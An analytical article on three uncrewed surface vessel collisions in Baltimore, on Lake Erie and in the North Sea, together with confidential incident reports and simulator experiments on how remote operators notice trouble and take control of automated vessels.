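Between August 2024 and September 2025, three uncrewed surface vessels collided with other craft while people elsewhere were responsible for them. These cases show what happens without a crew aboard, whereas the main difficulty with accidents on crewed ships is that this has to be imagined. Two supervisors were in a nearby boat during the Baltimore collision, while the only supervisor of the vessel on Lake Erie was at home. The third vessel sank in the North Sea, and investigators have not yet published the causes.

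### Baltimore: two watchers with a stop control

On 7 August 2024, the uncrewed surface vessel VICAR 602 was circling at six knots in Baltimore. Two people on an anchored boat were watching it and had a controller that could stop it. According to the US Coast Guard's report, both became distracted at 07:57. At 08:00 the vessel hit a rowing scull, and its engine went into neutral only after someone screamed.

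VICAR 602's automatic collision avoidance system was off. The two people supervising the vessel were in a boat inside the area the system checked for obstacles, so if it had been on, the vessel would presumably have kept reacting to them. With the system off, the vessel could circle without interruption, but the supervisors were the only protection for anyone else on the water.

Where the watchers were placed determined which safeguards the vessel had, and the arrangement for human supervision removed the automatic one. Each choice is easy to defend on its own. People in a nearby boat have a better view than people looking at a camera image, two watchers seem safer than one, and it makes sense to turn off a system that keeps responding to a harmless object.

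This can leave a vessel worse off than if nobody were supervising it. Suppose the software would miss one scull in 20, and the two watchers together would miss one in ten. If both the software and the watchers are working and their failures are independent, one scull in 200 goes undetected. With the software off, the watchers miss one in ten, which is twice the software's rate on its own.

Both watchers failed at the same time, from 07:57. The second may have added little, because people in the same small boat share conversations, equipment problems and distractions.

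At six knots, the vessel covers about 185 metres a minute, so it travelled more than 550 metres in the three minutes when neither person was watching. If its circle had a radius of 100 metres, it would have gone almost all the way round. A scull moving at three metres a second would have covered another 540 metres in that time, so a careful look around at 07:56 might have shown only open water. The rower was not much of a safeguard either, because rowers face away from the direction of travel.

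By a rough calculation, the watchers could safely look away for no more than about 30 seconds, a limit known as the vessel's neglect time. If they could pick out a scull 300 metres from the vessel, and the two craft were closing at six metres a second, they had 50 seconds before a collision. If they needed 20 of those seconds to grasp the situation, use the controller and let the vessel lose speed, 30 remained. The distraction lasted six times as long as this neglect time.

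The stop control seems to have worked, since the engine went into neutral. The required time was too long almost entirely because of the time spent noticing the problem. A faster link or a better controller would have saved a second or two out of three minutes.

A hazard analyst would also note that turning off collision avoidance was acceptable only while somebody was watching, but nothing checked that anybody was, so supervision could lapse unnoticed. Train drivers have long worked with vigilance devices that apply the brakes unless the driver responds at regular intervals. If VICAR 602 had needed a button press every 30 seconds, it would have gone into neutral by about 07:57:30, two and a half minutes before the collision. Such devices are better at detecting an absent or absorbed supervisor than a bored one, because people learn to press the button without looking up.

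Keeping the automatic safeguard would probably have been simpler. The watchers could have anchored outside the detection area, though their view would have been poorer. Alternatively, the software could have ignored a small patch of the chart around their boat. It would then have missed a scull passing close to the boat, but the watchers could see that water best. Ignoring a fixed direction would not have worked, because the bearing from a circling vessel to an anchored boat changes constantly.

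### Lake Erie: a vessel waiting for the morning

Three days later, on the evening of 10 August 2024, a motor boat ran over an uncrewed research vessel on Lake Erie, about five nautical miles off Monroe, Michigan. A laboratory of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the US government's ocean and weather agency, operated the vessel, a 15.7-foot SeaTrac SP-48 shaped like a surfboard. The NTSB published its findings on 27 October 2026.

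The vessel was not doing research at the time. Researchers had positioned it on Saturday evening so that they could guide it towards the shore on Sunday morning, collect water samples and monitor harmful algal blooms, according to the NOAA statement in WTOL 11's *NOAA claims ownership of watercraft found in Monroe County harbor*. It was in "adapted hold", a mode in which it returned to preset waypoints by itself whenever it drifted outside a radius of 150 feet (Schuler, 2026, *NTSB Calls for New Rules for Uncrewed Vessels After Lake Erie Collision*). A remote pilot was monitoring it from home, with its navigation cameras and video recording turned off, according to The Maritime Executive's *NTSB Calls for Better Regulation of USV Navigational Safety* (2026).

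At about 19:12, a 45-foot recreational boat hit the research vessel at about 20 knots. The boat heeled over and threw its operator to the deck. The operator got up, grabbed the helm and pulled both throttles back to stop. What remained of the research vessel had jammed in one of the boat's propeller pods, and the two craft came ashore still joined, as NOAA (2024) recorded in its incident log. The research vessel, worth about $186,000, was a total loss, and the boat sustained about $100,000 in damage. NOAA first said it had received no reports of injuries, but the boat's operator had suffered minor ones.

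The boat's operator had very little chance of seeing the vessel. Only about a foot of its hull showed above the water, in three-foot waves. Its fibreglass construction probably gave a weak radar echo, and it had no horn or other way to make a sound. If the hull became visible between the waves at 200 metres, which is only a guess, the operator had less than 20 seconds to spot it, identify it and turn.

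The boat also had few other means of detecting it. Swanson (2026), in *Lake Erie Accident Report Faults ‘Uncrewed Vessel’ Watchstanding*, noted that it had no Automatic Identification System (AIS) equipment, that its radar mast was folded down, and that the operator was not monitoring the VHF radio or a chart plotter. The regulations did not require a boat of that size to use AIS, radar or a chart plotter, and the operator had six decades of boating experience. The Maritime Executive's account suggests that an AIS receiver would have shown the research vessel's position, whereas Schuler's suggests that the AIS equipment typical of recreational boats in the area was unlikely to detect it. Both could be right if few of those boats carry a receiver, which they need to pick up another vessel's AIS signal.

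The uncrewed vessel's hold mode worked as intended. It compared the vessel's position with its waypoints and brought the vessel back when it drifted, but it did not account for traffic. The NTSB found that the vessel could not assess the situation or act to avoid a collision, which left the task to the pilot. The agency judged the pilot's monitoring passive and insufficient for an area that recreational boats often use.

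The arrangement mattered more than the pilot's diligence, although "passive" could suggest carelessness. With the cameras off and no AIS signal from the approaching boat, the Lake Erie pilot probably could not have detected it on the screen, however closely they watched. A display that showed the vessel safely inside its 150-foot circle would have been accurate until the moment of impact. The Baltimore watchers, by contrast, could have seen the scull by looking up.

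If the cameras had been on, the pilot could have been the better placed of the two to prevent the collision, because a 45-foot motor boat is much easier to see than a foot of fibreglass. If the vessel could move at three knots and had to travel 50 metres to be well clear of the boat's track, it would need 32 seconds. If the pilot needed another 40 seconds to notice the boat, decide and send the command, the boat would cover about 750 metres in those 72 seconds. Picking out a boat of that size on camera at that distance seems possible in daylight, though waves would sometimes have blocked the view from such a low hull.

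This would have been harder in practice because most boats that come within 750 metres pass harmlessly. A pilot on a busy route would have had to judge each approach, and dodging in the wrong direction could cause a collision. The hold mode could also have undone the manoeuvre. The vessel was set to turn back at 150 feet from the centre of the circle, and fifty metres is just beyond that. The pilot would have had to change mode first to keep the vessel from returning to the boat's path.

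The stop control that could have saved the scull in Baltimore would not have helped here, because the vessel was already holding position. Holding position is an obvious fallback, but on a route where other craft travel at 20 knots, it leaves a small, nearly invisible obstacle in the water. The SP-48 could not warn other people or move away by itself, so a person had to do one or the other.

The NTSB made six recommendations:

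- The Coast Guard should establish national safety standards for uncrewed vessels, including their visibility and collision avoidance.
- The Coast Guard should incorporate those standards into federal regulations.
- NOAA should require its uncrewed vessels to be sufficiently visible to other boaters where they operate.
- NOAA should test whether other boaters can detect them.
- NOAA should require remote monitoring that suits each vessel's actual autonomy, operating mode and location.
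- SeaTrac should redesign the SP-48, as far as practicable, to make it more visible.

Three of the six recommendations deal only with making the vessel easier to detect, and only one deals specifically with the remote pilot. This balance is understandable, since a brighter or taller vessel is easier for any attentive boater to avoid, without action from anyone ashore. Better visibility doesn't help when a boater is looking the other way, so the recommendation on monitoring matters most in that case. Its reference to "actual" autonomy is well chosen because the SP-48 in "Hold" mode needed as much human lookout as a vessel with no automation, even though "Hold" sounds like a state in which a vessel can look after itself.

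Suitable monitoring is harder to define. Keeping the cameras on is a start, but if a vessel waits overnight in a traffic lane, someone needs to watch the images for ten or twelve hours, some of them in darkness. If no one will do that, it may be better to wait somewhere else or launch in the morning.

The regulator is also part of the control structure. The Coast Guard drafted a circular on best practices for such vessels in September 2020, almost four years before the collision, and had been drafting an internal instruction since July 2021. Swanson quoted the NTSB's observation that neither had appeared by the time of its report. There is no way to know whether either document would have changed how NOAA ran the vessel that evening. According to the incident log, the Coast Guard had to ask for details of the vessel's operations, lighting and collision avoidance system after the collision.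 It could have judged the risk better if it had received them beforehand.

### X18 and Iceni Legend: what is established

The North Sea collision happened at 12:13 on 19 September 2025 in the Greater Gabbard wind farm, 25 nautical miles east of Felixstowe, England. The crew transfer vessel Iceni Legend, 22.4 metres long with six people on board, was taking personnel to a wind turbine. X18, an uncrewed vessel 4.58 metres long and weighing 840 kilograms, was carrying out an underwater survey. Iceni Legend's port bow struck X18's starboard side. X18 sank, and nobody has recovered the wreck. Iceni Legend took on water but returned to port without assistance, and nobody was hurt.

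These facts come from *Interim report on the investigation of the collision* (2026) by the Marine Accident Investigation Branch (MAIB), which investigates accidents involving British ships. The MAIB published it in September 2026 because the final report would not be ready within a year of the accident. The investigators have finished their work and are drafting the final report, which will go to the parties for a 30-day consultation. They have considered the conditions on the day, how well the vessels could see and communicate with each other, and the regulation of uncrewed vessels. The interim report does not give causes or describe what X18's remote operator saw or did.

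The Confidential Human Factors Incident Reporting Programme (CHIRP) publishes anonymous accounts of incidents with its own comments. Its *Collision between an uncrewed surface vessel (USV) and a crew transfer vessel* describes a crew transfer vessel near a wind farm that was heading into the bright reflection of the sun when it collided with a low-lying uncrewed vessel its crew had not seen. The uncrewed vessel sank immediately. CHIRP considered the crew's loss of situational awareness the primary cause. It also suspected that they had relied too much on their eyes and too little on radar and AIS, and suggested that they should have slowed down in such glare.

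The resemblance to X18 is strong, but CHIRP names neither vessel. If the two accounts describe the same event, anyone compiling a list of such accidents could easily count it twice. CHIRP was also interpreting a confidential report without the MAIB's access to evidence. Its explanation deals almost entirely with the crewed boat and does not establish whether anyone supervising the uncrewed vessel saw that boat coming.

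The MAIB lists clear skies and "sun low in the sky", but shortly after noon British Summer Time in mid-September, the sun at that latitude is nearly 40 degrees above the horizon. Sunlight can still dazzle from that height when it reflects off waves, but the time of day supports the theory that a low sun blinded the crew less well than the MAIB's description does. The final report may resolve this.

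The loss of X18 also shows how evidence can be lost when an uncrewed vessel sinks. A crew can usually describe what they saw, but X18 had nobody on board and its wreck is on the seabed, so an account of its side of the collision has to come from data that reached the shore and from whoever was monitoring the vessel. The Lake Erie vessel survived in pieces, but its video recording was off. A company that wants to learn from its accidents therefore has a reason to keep recording during quiet hours, even if nobody is watching the video.

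### Danger that people could see

In two other confidential reports, the people in charge had much more warning. CHIRP's *Near miss between an uncrewed surface vessel (USV) and a large number* describes a USV leaving a fuelling jetty in a harbour with a support boat beside it. A large number of incoming sailing yachts surrounded the two craft, which could no longer manoeuvre safely, but there was no collision.

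CHIRP thought the traffic had overwhelmed the team's ability to keep track of every yacht and its intentions. This problem differs from the missing scull or the invisible motor boat, because the team could hardly have overlooked the yachts as a group. Tracking them better would not have created more room, and stopping might not have helped much either, since yachts under sail need space to get around an obstacle.

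The useful time to decide was earlier, at the jetty, because a vessel leaving harbour can no longer wait once it is among the traffic. CHIRP advises seafarers to stay put when the situation is unclear. It also suspected that the team had assumed other boats would give way because departures were routine. This is plausible, but it is a guess about what people were thinking when all they had done was describe a near miss in confidence.

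The human supervisors had the most time to act in CHIRP's *Unmanned survey vessel (USV) capsizes*. The weather worsened while the vessel was at sea. The marine team raised concerns, but the mission continued under commercial pressure and took the vessel beyond its planned limits. It capsized in busy waters on the way home and was eventually recovered.

Here the inadequate control action came from the top of the control structure. Managers extended the mission, the marine team carried out the instruction, and the vessel stayed out until conditions exceeded what it could handle. Every part of the control structure below the managers may have worked correctly. According to CHIRP, the operations team understood the danger but the commercial team did not, so the feedback existed in the organisation but did not change the decision of those with authority.

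A remote operator's power to intervene depends partly on permission. The master of a crewed ship who refuses to stay out in a rising storm can point to the lives on board. An operator ashore has a weaker argument when only a machine seems to be at risk, and CHIRP asked whether the decision-makers in this case had accepted more risk because the vessel was uncrewed. But other people can still be harmed. A capsized vessel drifting in a busy waterway is a hazard to everyone there, and those who try to recover it may face moving parts and live electrical systems. CHIRP also pointed to an IMO decision that state-funded rescue services do not have to recover unmanned vessels.

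The report gives only one side. The managers might say that the forecast was uncertain or that the limits were conservative, but readers cannot judge this because the short published account omits the wind speed, the length of the extension and the limits themselves.

### Failure to notice and failure to act

"The operator did not intervene" is a true description of nearly all these events, but it covers several different problems.

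| Event | What the supervisors knew | What they could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Baltimore | Nothing about the scull while distracted, though they could have looked | Stopped the vessel immediately |
| Lake Erie | Probably nothing, since the cameras were off | Moved the vessel, with about a minute's notice |
| X18 | Not yet published | Not yet published |
| Harbour near miss | Yachts on all sides, too many to follow | Very little after leaving the jetty |
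| Capsize | Worsening weather, well in advance | Brought the vessel home, if managers had agreed |

These incidents have few remedies in common. An alarm that a scull was approaching might have been enough in Baltimore, where the people watching had a working control within reach. On Lake Erie, an alarm would have needed a sensor to trigger it and a pilot ready to drive the vessel away. In the harbour, an alarm would have given nobody any new information. More attention would not have prevented the capsize, because the marine team had noticed the danger but lacked the authority to act on it.

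A company that treats all five as lapses of attention will probably respond with more training and stricter instructions to keep watch. Those might help a distracted crew for a while, but they do not fix a camera that is switched off, a lack of space in a harbour or an operator's lack of authority to end a mission.

Noticing and acting are less separate than they appear in the table. People tend to stop looking for problems they can't do anything useful about, so a vessel that is hard to move may also get less attention. On Lake Erie, the hold mode left the pilot with no regular task, which may partly explain the passive monitoring. None of the published accounts establishes this, but it would be a mistake to assume that a person's attention doesn't depend on the work.

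The two best-documented collisions also did not test the later stages of intervention, because the supervisors do not seem to have noticed anything until it was too late. The Baltimore case shows that the engine could go into neutral, but not how long the watchers would have needed to recognise a collision course or whether they would have chosen to stop instead of turning. On Lake Erie, nobody knows whether the pilot could have moved the vessel out of the way in a minute. Curing the inattention could therefore expose any weaknesses in the later stages.

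### Three collisions, and an unknown number of quiet hours

The Baltimore accident shows that two people in a nearby boat, with a stop control and a clear view, are not always enough to protect other craft from an uncrewed vessel. However, one accident, or even three, cannot show how often such an arrangement fails.

Accident reports alone can't establish a collision rate, because the rate also depends on the hours of operation, and nobody has a full count of those. Three collisions would amount to one every 33,000 hours or so if the vessels had operated for 100,000 hours, but one every 3.3 million or so if they had operated for ten million.

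The authorities do not know about all the vessels. *Coast Guard Issues Notice on Unmanned Vessels* (Marine Technology News, 2026) reports that the US Coast Guard discovered several uncrewed operations in and near the approaches to major West Coast ports whose operators had not coordinated in advance with the local Coast Guard port authorities. If officials learn of some operations only by coming across them, they cannot add up the hours those vessels spend at sea.

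The operating time on record proves little about collision risk. MarineLink's *Coast Guard Wraps Up Seasonal Great Lakes USV Evaluation* (2026) reports that the Coast Guard ran six 33-foot wind- and solar-powered vessels on the Great Lakes from April to November 2026. If all six were out continuously, that is roughly 30,000 vessel-hours. Even if there were no collisions in that time, the record would only just rule out a true rate of one collision per 10,000 hours by the usual standard, because that rate would still produce no collisions about 5% of the time. For a vessel at sea all year, that rate means almost one collision annually.

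Operating hours also differ in risk. A vessel's safety record on open water in the middle of a lake is weak evidence of how safe it is beside a rowing course or in a wind farm, and its record while somebody is watching a camera is weak evidence of how safe it is in hold mode with the cameras off. A total that combines these hours could make a dangerous arrangement look safe by averaging it with many low-risk hours.

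Even if the count were complete, three collisions would give only a rough estimate of the long-run average. If collisions happen at random, a count of three is compatible with an average of about 0.6 to 8.8 over a similar period. But the count is incomplete. The Maritime Executive's *New video shows rare drone on drone boat collision off California* describes a collision between two uncrewed boats, one of several setbacks in the US Navy's programme. According to the article, collisions caused by people happen regularly, but unmanned ones attract extra attention.

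This publicity may make uncrewed vessels look worse than they are, but underreporting has the opposite effect. CHIRP records a near miss only if someone chooses to report it, and a small vessel's brush with a buoy at night may go unrecorded. The net effect is unknown, so correcting for it in either direction would be rash.

Crewed vessels also collide because of poor lookouts, so comparison with them does not settle the matter. On 19 July 2024, less than three weeks before the Baltimore collision, a bulk carrier and a towing vessel collided in the Houston Ship Channel, and one of the towing vessel's crew died. NTSB's *Cellphone Use and Lack of Proper Lookout Leads to Fatal Vessel Collision* (2026) attributes the collision to distraction and a poor lookout. The pilot directing the bulk carrier had been on a phone call unrelated to the ship's operation. NTSB's *Collision between US Coast Guard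 Cutter Winslow Griesser and Center-console Boat Desakata* (2023) identifies an inadequate lookout on both vessels and the difficulty of detecting small boats by radar. The problems on this crewed cutter were much the same as those on Lake Erie.

Distraction and poor lookout are therefore not unique to remote supervision, and these cases cannot show whether it makes them more common. But it seems that the lookout could fail more completely on the uncrewed vessels. An inattentive person on a ship's bridge may still hear an engine or glimpse a shape through the window. The pilot of the vessel on Lake Erie could not get a chance warning like this while its cameras were off.

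X18 and the SP-48 were each less than five metres long, so they could do little damage. A large cargo ship would be far easier for others to see and would carry better sensors, but it could not stop or dodge in a few seconds. Lessons about being seen may not apply to such ships, but a three-minute lapse of attention could be considerably more dangerous.

Over the next few years, operators could collect better evidence by logging the hours spent in each mode, whether anyone was watching, and every time a person stopped or diverted a vessel. Records of interventions would produce useful numbers soonest, because interventions are presumably far more common than collisions. To show from collision records alone, with 95% confidence, that an operating arrangement causes fewer than one collision per 100,000 hours, a company would need about 300,000 hours without a collision, or ten vessels at sea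 continuously for nearly three and a half years.

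## Simulator experiments: how well people take control

A simulator can stage more emergencies in an afternoon than a fleet of uncrewed vessels is likely to meet in years, and nobody gets hurt if a participant reacts too late. Much of the research on remote operators uses simulators to test an argument that Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, made in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a short paper about industrial plants and aircraft cockpits.

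### Bainbridge's argument

Designers who regard operators as unreliable automate as much of the work as they can. Operators are left with the tasks the designers could not automate, which are often the hardest. They have to monitor the automation and take over when it goes wrong, and Bainbridge argued that automation makes people worse at both.

Taking over requires manual skill. An experienced plant operator moves a process to a new level with a few well-timed actions, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct repeatedly. These skills fade without use, so a former expert who has spent years monitoring may perform like a beginner. A remote operator with faded skills might turn a vessel too far and then correct too far the other way. It would then be hard to tell whether the original fault or the operator's steering was making the vessel swing.

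Knowledge fades in a similar way. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants were relying on operators who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would not have the same skills. Remote operation centres will face the same problem if they first hire former ship's officers and later recruit people who have never been to sea.

Operators also need time to learn what the process is doing. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. The MUNIN project's plan allowed ten minutes for a routine check of each ship, and an operator who had to take over in an emergency would have far less time.

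Citing vigilance experiments that Norman Mackworth published in 1950, Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot watch a nearly unchanging display effectively for more than about half an hour. She concluded that automatic alarms are necessary, but then somebody has to notice when the alarms fail. Making operators keep a log does not solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. The Royal Majesty ran aground even though its crew plotted its position every hour.

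Being out of the loop is a separate problem from poor vigilance. An operator can watch the screen closely and still not know what the automation has been doing or why. Someone returning from another task may also be fully alert but not know this.

*The ironies of human factors* (2025), a reply to Bainbridge, argues that human factors specialists tend to treat variation in human performance as a liability to eliminate or control, although few of their own solutions would work without it. Bainbridge made a related point when she wrote that operators have to fill the gaps in written procedures. This criticism matters for simulator studies because most scenarios have a correct answer that the experimenter chose in advance. Experimenters can count how often people fall short of that answer, but the scenarios give people little opportunity to show how well they improvise.

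Experiments can test fairly easily whether uneventful monitoring or a break in attention slows people's responses. The loss of skill over months or years is much harder to study, because a half-hour session is too short for skills to fade.

### The cost of two minutes away

Dynamic positioning is a computer system that uses a vessel's propellers and thrusters to hold it in place against wind and current. Its operator has little to do until something fails, and may then have to act quickly to prevent a collision with a nearby platform. The job therefore resembles supervising an autonomous vessel.

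*Change detection support for supervisory controllers of highly automated systems* (van der Kleij, Hueting and Schraagen, 2018) examines how people recover after an interruption. The researchers, from the Dutch research organisation TNO, trained 22 students on a simulated positioning display. They based the scenarios on records of real incidents, and two experienced operators checked them.

The students watched nine values, including wind strength, thruster power and distance from the intended position. Partway through a scenario, up to six of the values could start to rise or fall, or a value could freeze as if a sensor had failed. A loud alarm then prompted the student to choose one of six responses, from "OK" to "Detach". Students could consult the rules for choosing throughout.

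The team varied two conditions and tested all four combinations. In half of the scenarios, the students spent roughly the last two minutes before the alarm on an unrelated task that required memory and attention switching. In half of the scenarios with this task and half of those without it, the display put an arrow beside any value that had recently changed by a significant amount. Each student completed three scenarios in each combination.

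| Condition | Correct responses | Average time for a correct response | Mental effort (0 to 150) | Self-rated awareness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watching throughout, no arrows | 80% | 14.6 s | 50 | 64% |
| Watching throughout, with arrows | 70% | 14.8 s | 53 | 64% |
| Interrupted, no arrows | 58% | 26.4 s | 79 | 59% |
| Interrupted, with arrows | 78% | 23.9 s | 67 | 65% |

Without arrows, two minutes away from the display reduced accuracy from 80% to 58% and added nearly 12 seconds to the response time. In the missed-boat example, the operator had 20 seconds to spare, so this delay would use more than half of that margin. A vessel at 12 knots would travel about 73 metres in that time.

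The arrows brought accuracy almost back to the level of students who had watched throughout, but helped much less with speed. Van der Kleij and colleagues explained this with an earlier theory that people recover from an interruption in two stages, remembering what they were doing and finding out what has changed. The arrows helped only with finding the changes.

The evidence for any gain in speed is also fairly weak. The arrows saved interrupted students 2.5 seconds on average. The team used a one-sided test because they had predicted the direction of this difference, which was statistically significant in that test but would not have reached the usual threshold in a two-sided one.

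Van der Kleij and colleagues concluded that the arrows increased the workload of students who were not interrupted, and suggested that operators might need such help only at certain times. But the average difference was about three points on a 150-point scale, and they reported no direct test of it. The students' complaints that the arrows distracted them are probably better evidence. Such an aid might still be worth having if operators are often interrupted, as they would be when supervising several vessels.

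The arrows have a more basic limitation for spreading faults because they marked only values that had changed. A frozen value produced no arrow, but to recognise a thruster fault, a student might have to notice that the thruster's power had stayed the same while the vessel drifted out of position. The published averages do not separate frozen values from changing ones, so they do not show whether the arrows helped students with this kind of fault or distracted them from it.

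The students also never took control. They clicked on a response after an alarm signalled that a decision was due, so their times include understanding the problem and deciding what to do, but not noticing a problem without an alarm or steering out of it.

### Thirty-two people and a canal ferry

*Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels* (Veitch, Alsos and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU) that came closer to a remote operator's job. The 32 participants supervised simulated vessels and intervened twice, first in a handover and then in a takeover. The collision data in Cheng and colleagues' Bayesian network appear to come from the same experiment, and their paper describes the set-up in more detail.

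Half of the participants were licensed navigators, and the other half regularly played video games. They supervised a virtual copy of milliAmpere2, a small passenger ferry that NTNU built to cross a 100-metre canal in Trondheim. The ferry went back and forth by itself until two boats created a situation it could not handle.

When the first boat came within 40 metres, the ferry slowed to a stop to let it pass. Nothing on the ferry had broken, and stopping was the right response to the first boat, but it put the ferry in the path of a second. The participant had to notice this, press a button to switch to manual control and steer clear with a joystick.

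The researchers varied five conditions, each with two levels. A main effect is the average difference one condition makes across all levels of the others. An interaction occurs when the effect of one condition depends on the level of another.

| Condition | Levels | Veitch and colleagues | Cheng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background | Navigator or gamer | Neither group did better overall | No significant effect |
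| Monitoring before the event | 5 or 30 minutes | More boredom after 30 minutes, but only minor effects on performance | Significant only in combination with available time |
| Number of ferries | One or three | Worse with three | Second-largest effect, with traffic also heavier |
| Available time | 20 or 60 seconds | Worse with 20 | Largest effect |
| Support | With or without | Worse without decision support | Third-largest effect, measured as a warning |

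Cheng and colleagues used simulator logs, recorded five times a second, to measure how long participants took to press the button and how close the boats came. In interviews, they asked whether participants had noticed the danger and had a plan for avoiding it.

Ten of the 13 collisions happened before the participant took control from the automation. This fits the accidents in Baltimore and on Lake Erie, where the supervisors do not seem to have got as far as choosing a manoeuvre. It suggests that an operating company would gain more from helping people to notice trouble and decide sooner than from improving the joystick.

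Participants had less time to take over adequately than the two time limits suggest. Cheng and colleagues measured available time up to the collision, so a participant who pressed the button after 19 of the 20 seconds counted as having taken over in time. They therefore also scored the quality of each takeover. A takeover was adequate only if both boats were still more than 15.4 metres from the ferry, the combined length of the two vessels. A boat travelling at 5 knots covers that distance in six seconds, so a participant in the 20-second condition had about 14 seconds to take over adequately.

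The poorer performance with three ferries is hard to attribute to the number of ferries alone. According to Cheng and colleagues, participants with one ferry monitored fewer than ten boats, while those with three monitored 15 and had to switch their main view from ferry to ferry. The extra traffic and the switching could each have caused some of the difference. Even so, the result gives companies little reason to base staffing on a high fan-out figure. *Foundation models on the bridge* (2025), a paper on using artificial intelligence to detect hazards at sea, reported that there was no known published demonstration of one operator reliably supervising several vessels in realistic conditions.

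The small effect of monitoring time is consistent with Bainbridge's argument. The decline in vigilance she described should become serious at about 30 minutes, so the experiment tested only its beginning. The interaction with available time also fits her argument, because a five-second delay caused by boredom would make little difference to an operator with 60 seconds to respond but could cause a collision if the operator had 20.

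Gamers resemble the later generations of operators Bainbridge worried about, because they never acquired a seafarer's skills. Their results are mildly reassuring for a small ferry steered by joystick, a task that suits them well. Handling a loaded cargo ship would depend much more on knowing how a heavy hull responds and what other ships are likely to do.

Finding no significant difference between two groups of 16 is also weak evidence that they perform equally well. If navigators failed 20% of the time and gamers 50%, an experiment of this size with one trial each would miss the difference about half the time or more. The interactions are even less certain, because five conditions with two levels each make 32 combinations, and 32 participants provide only about one person for each.

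### What a warning is worth

The trials with heavy traffic and three ferries give a rough estimate of how much time a warning saves. In these few trials, people needed 20 to 60 seconds to notice the danger and take over when they had no warning, while most needed less than 20 seconds with one.

The times assumed for the missed boat were 40 seconds to notice it, 20 to understand the situation and 10 to decide. The dynamic-positioning students took about 15 to 26 seconds to understand and decide after an alarm. *Foundation models on the bridge* cites experiments by Shyshova and colleagues (2024) on highly automated inland vessels, which suggest that takeovers are likely to last more than 20 seconds even in simplified scenarios. The assumed total of 30 seconds for understanding and deciding is therefore reasonable, if slightly cautious.

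The 40 seconds for noticing may not be too long, even though the whole unaided takeover in the ferry experiment lasted less than a minute. The ferry operators' map showed the boats around them, whereas the missed boat had disappeared from the display, so the experiment provides no estimate of how long people would need to find it.

The value of a warning also depends on whether the automation can detect that it needs help. The ferry could do this easily because its software detected both boats and the experimenters had defined two boats on a collision course as beyond its limits. If a fault has spread through a vessel, the automation may have no evidence that it needs help.

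One reason is that the program that checks for trouble may use the same bad data as the program that steers, as on the Royal Majesty. A fault can also look like a normal command, as the Dali's loose wire did.

Bainbridge described another possibility, in which automatic control "camouflages" a failure by compensating for it. Suppose a vessel with two propellers slowly loses thrust on one side and tends to turn. The autopilot applies a little opposite rudder to stay on course, adding half a degree every minute. The display shows a steady heading, so the heading alarm doesn't sound. After 70 minutes the rudder reaches its limit of 35 degrees, and the vessel starts to swing off course.

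The autopilot would then hand over a vessel with no rudder left to correct the turn, and the operator would receive the handover request only at the end of the available time. Bainbridge recommended that automatic systems also watch for unusual movement in the variables they control. An alarm at ten degrees of sustained rudder would have sounded after 20 minutes, leaving 50 minutes to slow down or investigate.

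These cases limit how far the decision-support result applies to spreading faults. Veitch and colleagues found that people performed worse when support was unavailable, which is a good reason to provide it. But that comparison doesn't show how people perform when support appears to work but has missed the danger. Operators who know they have no warning system may watch more carefully than those who, like the officers of the Royal Majesty, trust a silent one.

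A useful experiment would include a third condition, in which the support stays on but has lost track of a boat. Participants would also need an independent source that still showed the boat, such as a camera image. If people with faulty support did worse than people with none, designers would have to weigh that harm against the benefit the many times the support works.

### Handover first, takeover second

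All the participants in Veitch and colleagues' experiment had their handover before their takeover, so it is hard to tell how much of any difference between the two came from the type of intervention and how much from the order. By the second event, participants had practised with the controls and knew that the ferry could get into trouble, which probably made the takeover easier.

The order could also have had the opposite effect. Participants had received a request for help from the automation the first time, so they might have waited for another that never came. Tiredness might have slowed them too. Randomly assigning the other conditions does not remove these effects, because every participant went through the same sequence.

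The usual solution is to have half of the participants do the takeover first. This would help, but the order effects might not cancel out, because somebody who has just discovered a danger that the automation missed will probably trust it less for the rest of the session. Giving each person only one event would avoid this, but the study would need twice as many participants for the same number of takeovers and handovers.

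The fixed order does not invalidate the comparisons among the five conditions, such as 20 seconds against 60 seconds. Cheng and colleagues' comparison of trials with and without a warning also shows the effect of a handover request better than simply comparing the first event with the second.

### From a half-hour session to a working watch

An emergency in a simulator cannot come as a complete surprise. If a real vessel needed an urgent takeover once in 500 hours, emergencies would be 1,000 times as frequent in a 30-minute session that included one. People watch more carefully for events they expect, so failure rates in the experiments are probably lower than they would be in quiet real operations.

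Cheng and colleagues also excluded two errors that matter a great deal in service. They required participants to keep monitoring the screens and made sure everyone could see and hear the warnings. Their network therefore assumes that an operator is watching and notices the alarm, whereas nobody was watching in Baltimore.

The effect on the estimates could be large. Suppose an operator is absorbed in something else for a tenth of the watch, and each lapse lasts long enough for them to miss an emergency that allows 60 seconds. If attentive operators never failed, as in the ferry experiment, the overall failure rate would be about 10%. If they failed in 25% of emergencies, the overall rate would be about 33%.

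Neither experiment measured unnecessary interventions thoroughly. In the ferry's collision scenario, taking over was always correct, so someone who distrusted the automation and took control at the first sign of another boat would have scored well. In service, the same person might interfere with sound manoeuvres and neglect other vessels. The dynamic-positioning experiment did better because "OK" was a possible response, but it reported only the overall number of correct answers.

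The ferry's small size and low speed also limit how far the results apply to other ships. On a cargo ship, the same operator might need to act minutes earlier, when the other vessel was farther away and the danger was less obvious. The operator would have more time in open water, but part of it would pass before anyone could be sure an intervention was necessary.

Staged exercises are more realistic but usually provide less precise measurements. *Reframing Procedures and Teamwork for Man Overboard (MOB) Scenarios* (Bram, Costa and colleagues, 2025) compared how a single operator on board a small ferry would deal with a person overboard when working alone and when working with a colleague ashore. Fabricius, Sjöblom and Nilsson staged an exercise on an uncrewed river ferry that combined a person overboard, a fire, an evacuation and a lost connection to shore. Professional rescue services took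 part, along with a simulated remote operator and simulated passengers. The researchers observed problems with coordination, communication, situational awareness and physical access to the ferry.

These exercises cover what happens after an operator has taken control, when steering may be only a small part of the job. An operator ashore can stop a ferry but cannot pull a passenger out of the water, and may be unable to stop the ferry if the connection fails. The exercises provide no takeover time to compare with the 20 seconds from the inland vessels.

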